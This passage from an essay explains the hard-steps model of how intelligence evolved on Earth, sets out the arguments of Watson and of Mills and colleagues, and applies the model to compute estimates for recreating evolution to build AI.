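The overall chance of success is about λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ / n!.

Suppose intelligence can evolve on a planet only through two successive steps, which would take 50 billion and 500 billion years on average. If the planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, the chance of finishing both in time is about 0.1 × 0.01 / 2, or one in 2,000. On planets where both steps happen in time, each takes 1.67 billion years on average, even though the second is ten times as hard as the first.

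Robin Hanson, an economist who developed Carter's model, illustrated this with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. When all five are opened within the hour, the two easy locks typically take about as long as expected, and each of the other three takes about a quarter to a third of an hour. Anyone who heard only about successes could not tell the 1-hour lock from the 100-hour one. This also undermines Brooks's ranking, because the time evolution took over a hard step reflects the time available much more than the step's difficulty.

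Watson (2025) applies the result to Earth in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Carter assumed that the planet would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years. People appeared after 4.5 billion years, close to the middle of that period, which fits a single hard step. More recent models predict that Earth has only another billion years or so before it becomes too hot or plants run out of carbon dioxide, which fits three to six steps.

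The same reasoning limits the number of steps. The chance that all n random points fall within the first 80 per cent of the line is 0.8ⁿ. The table assumes that Earth will be habitable for 5.6 billion years in total.

| Hard steps | Average gap (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.27 | 1% |
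| 100 | 0.06 | 2 in 10 billion |

The model thus allows for a few very unlikely events but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that luck cannot have sped up the evolution of the brain at every stage over the last few billion years. It is also unlikely to have helped more than once since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps, the chance that one of the first four happened in that time is about half a per cent.

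### Were there any hard steps?

The model shows what follows if there were hard steps. Carter believed there were because intelligence took 4.5 billion years to evolve, which is of the same order as the Earth's habitable life. Biology and the physics of stars seem unrelated, so the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence could be almost anything. If it were much shorter than the life of the Sun, people should have appeared much earlier. If it were about equal, that would be a strange coincidence. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that intelligent life is rare.

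The strength of this argument depends on how wide a range "almost anything" covers. Suppose the average time for intelligence to evolve is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from a million years to 10²⁰ years. Ruling out everything below a billion years leaves eleven orders of magnitude. Ten of them are above 10 billion years, so intelligence is very probably rare. If the range instead stopped at 10¹² years, only two of the remaining three orders would be above 10 billion years, and the odds that intelligence is rare would be two to one. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one range over the other.

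Mills and colleagues dispute a different premise, that only bad luck could have delayed the arrival of people. Earth was unfit for animals for much of its history, mainly because its air contained too little oxygen. If the planet's chemistry needed billions of years to change, intelligence may have evolved about as soon as it could. Geology would then explain the coincidence, since Earth became suitable for people only late in its habitable life.

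They also doubt that events which happened once must have been improbable. In their survey of eight earlier lists of hard steps, the most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but there are other explanations for that:

- The other instances may have died out. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, which biologists long regarded as a unique event. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. Had it lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would have heard of it.
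- The first success may have blocked later ones by using up the opportunity. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, with two different pigments, and the two groups may have left no room for a third.
- A success may have destroyed the conditions that allowed it. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and then photosynthesis filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model, and these explanations mostly describe what could have happened. Nobody has found fossils of a separate line of complex cells, for example. But they need only a plausible alternative to show that uniqueness is weak evidence of improbability, and *Paulinella* is a good one.

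Watson defends the model by including the delays in it. He accepts that the environment changed slowly but argues that unlikely biological events started the changes. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells diversified for more than a billion years before large animals appeared. If those delays would follow on any planet that got that far, they leave less time for the unlikely events to happen. Subtracting 1.5 billion years from 5.6 billion leaves 4.1 billion. With about 1.1 billion years still to come, the average gap implies two or three hard steps, which is also Watson's estimate.

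He counts the even spacing of the candidates in the model's favour. By Mills and colleagues' dating, the four gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. However, the model predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets. On any one planet, the gaps between five random points should vary more than these do, with a standard deviation of about 85 per cent of the average, or 0.7 billion years here. Four gaps are too few to count heavily against the model, but their regularity isn't evidence for it either.

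Astronomers may be able to test the two views by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson expects them to find some atmospheres like Earth's before oxygen built up, but probably none like its later ones. If there are no hard steps, they should find the full range, from atmospheres like the early Earth's to ones like today's, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar research.

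### Which steps matter for AI

Even if Watson is right, most of the hard steps would not make AI harder to build, because an engineer does not need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell nucleus. Of the five popular candidates, only the origin of animals, which brought nervous systems, and the origin of *Homo sapiens* have much to do with minds. All eight lists include *Homo sapiens*, but partly because their purpose was to explain how people came to exist, so this is hardly independent evidence that the last step was difficult.

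Luck does matter to someone who wants to repeat the whole search. Erdil estimated that allowing for it would raise Cotra's bound by at most six orders of magnitude. This seems too little, because he began with a model of Hanson's in which only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. But the chance of completing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, so a run k times as long is kⁿ times as likely to succeed, whereas k separate runs improve the odds only k-fold. To make up a factor of 10²⁰, a single run would have to be longer by about:

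k = 10^(20/n)

Hanson's central estimate is six hard steps, which makes k about 2,000. The lowest number he considers plausible is three, which makes k about 5 million, close to Erdil's maximum.

Erdil also argued that no adjustment may be needed, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years and hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Ahuja and Schmidt accept that anyone who agrees with both points can ignore luck. But this spacing only rules out two hard steps in that period. The last hard step could still be the one that separated humans from other apes, without any change to the model.

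That step would be the cheapest to repeat, however. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people. Even if that many human ancestors had been alive throughout the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, each with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total would be:

10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP

Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough to simulate those 6 million years about 50,000 times. Her bound would therefore still cover the last step if it had a one in 50,000 chance of happening in that time. But every repeat would have to start from a working simulation of an ape's brain, which nobody has.
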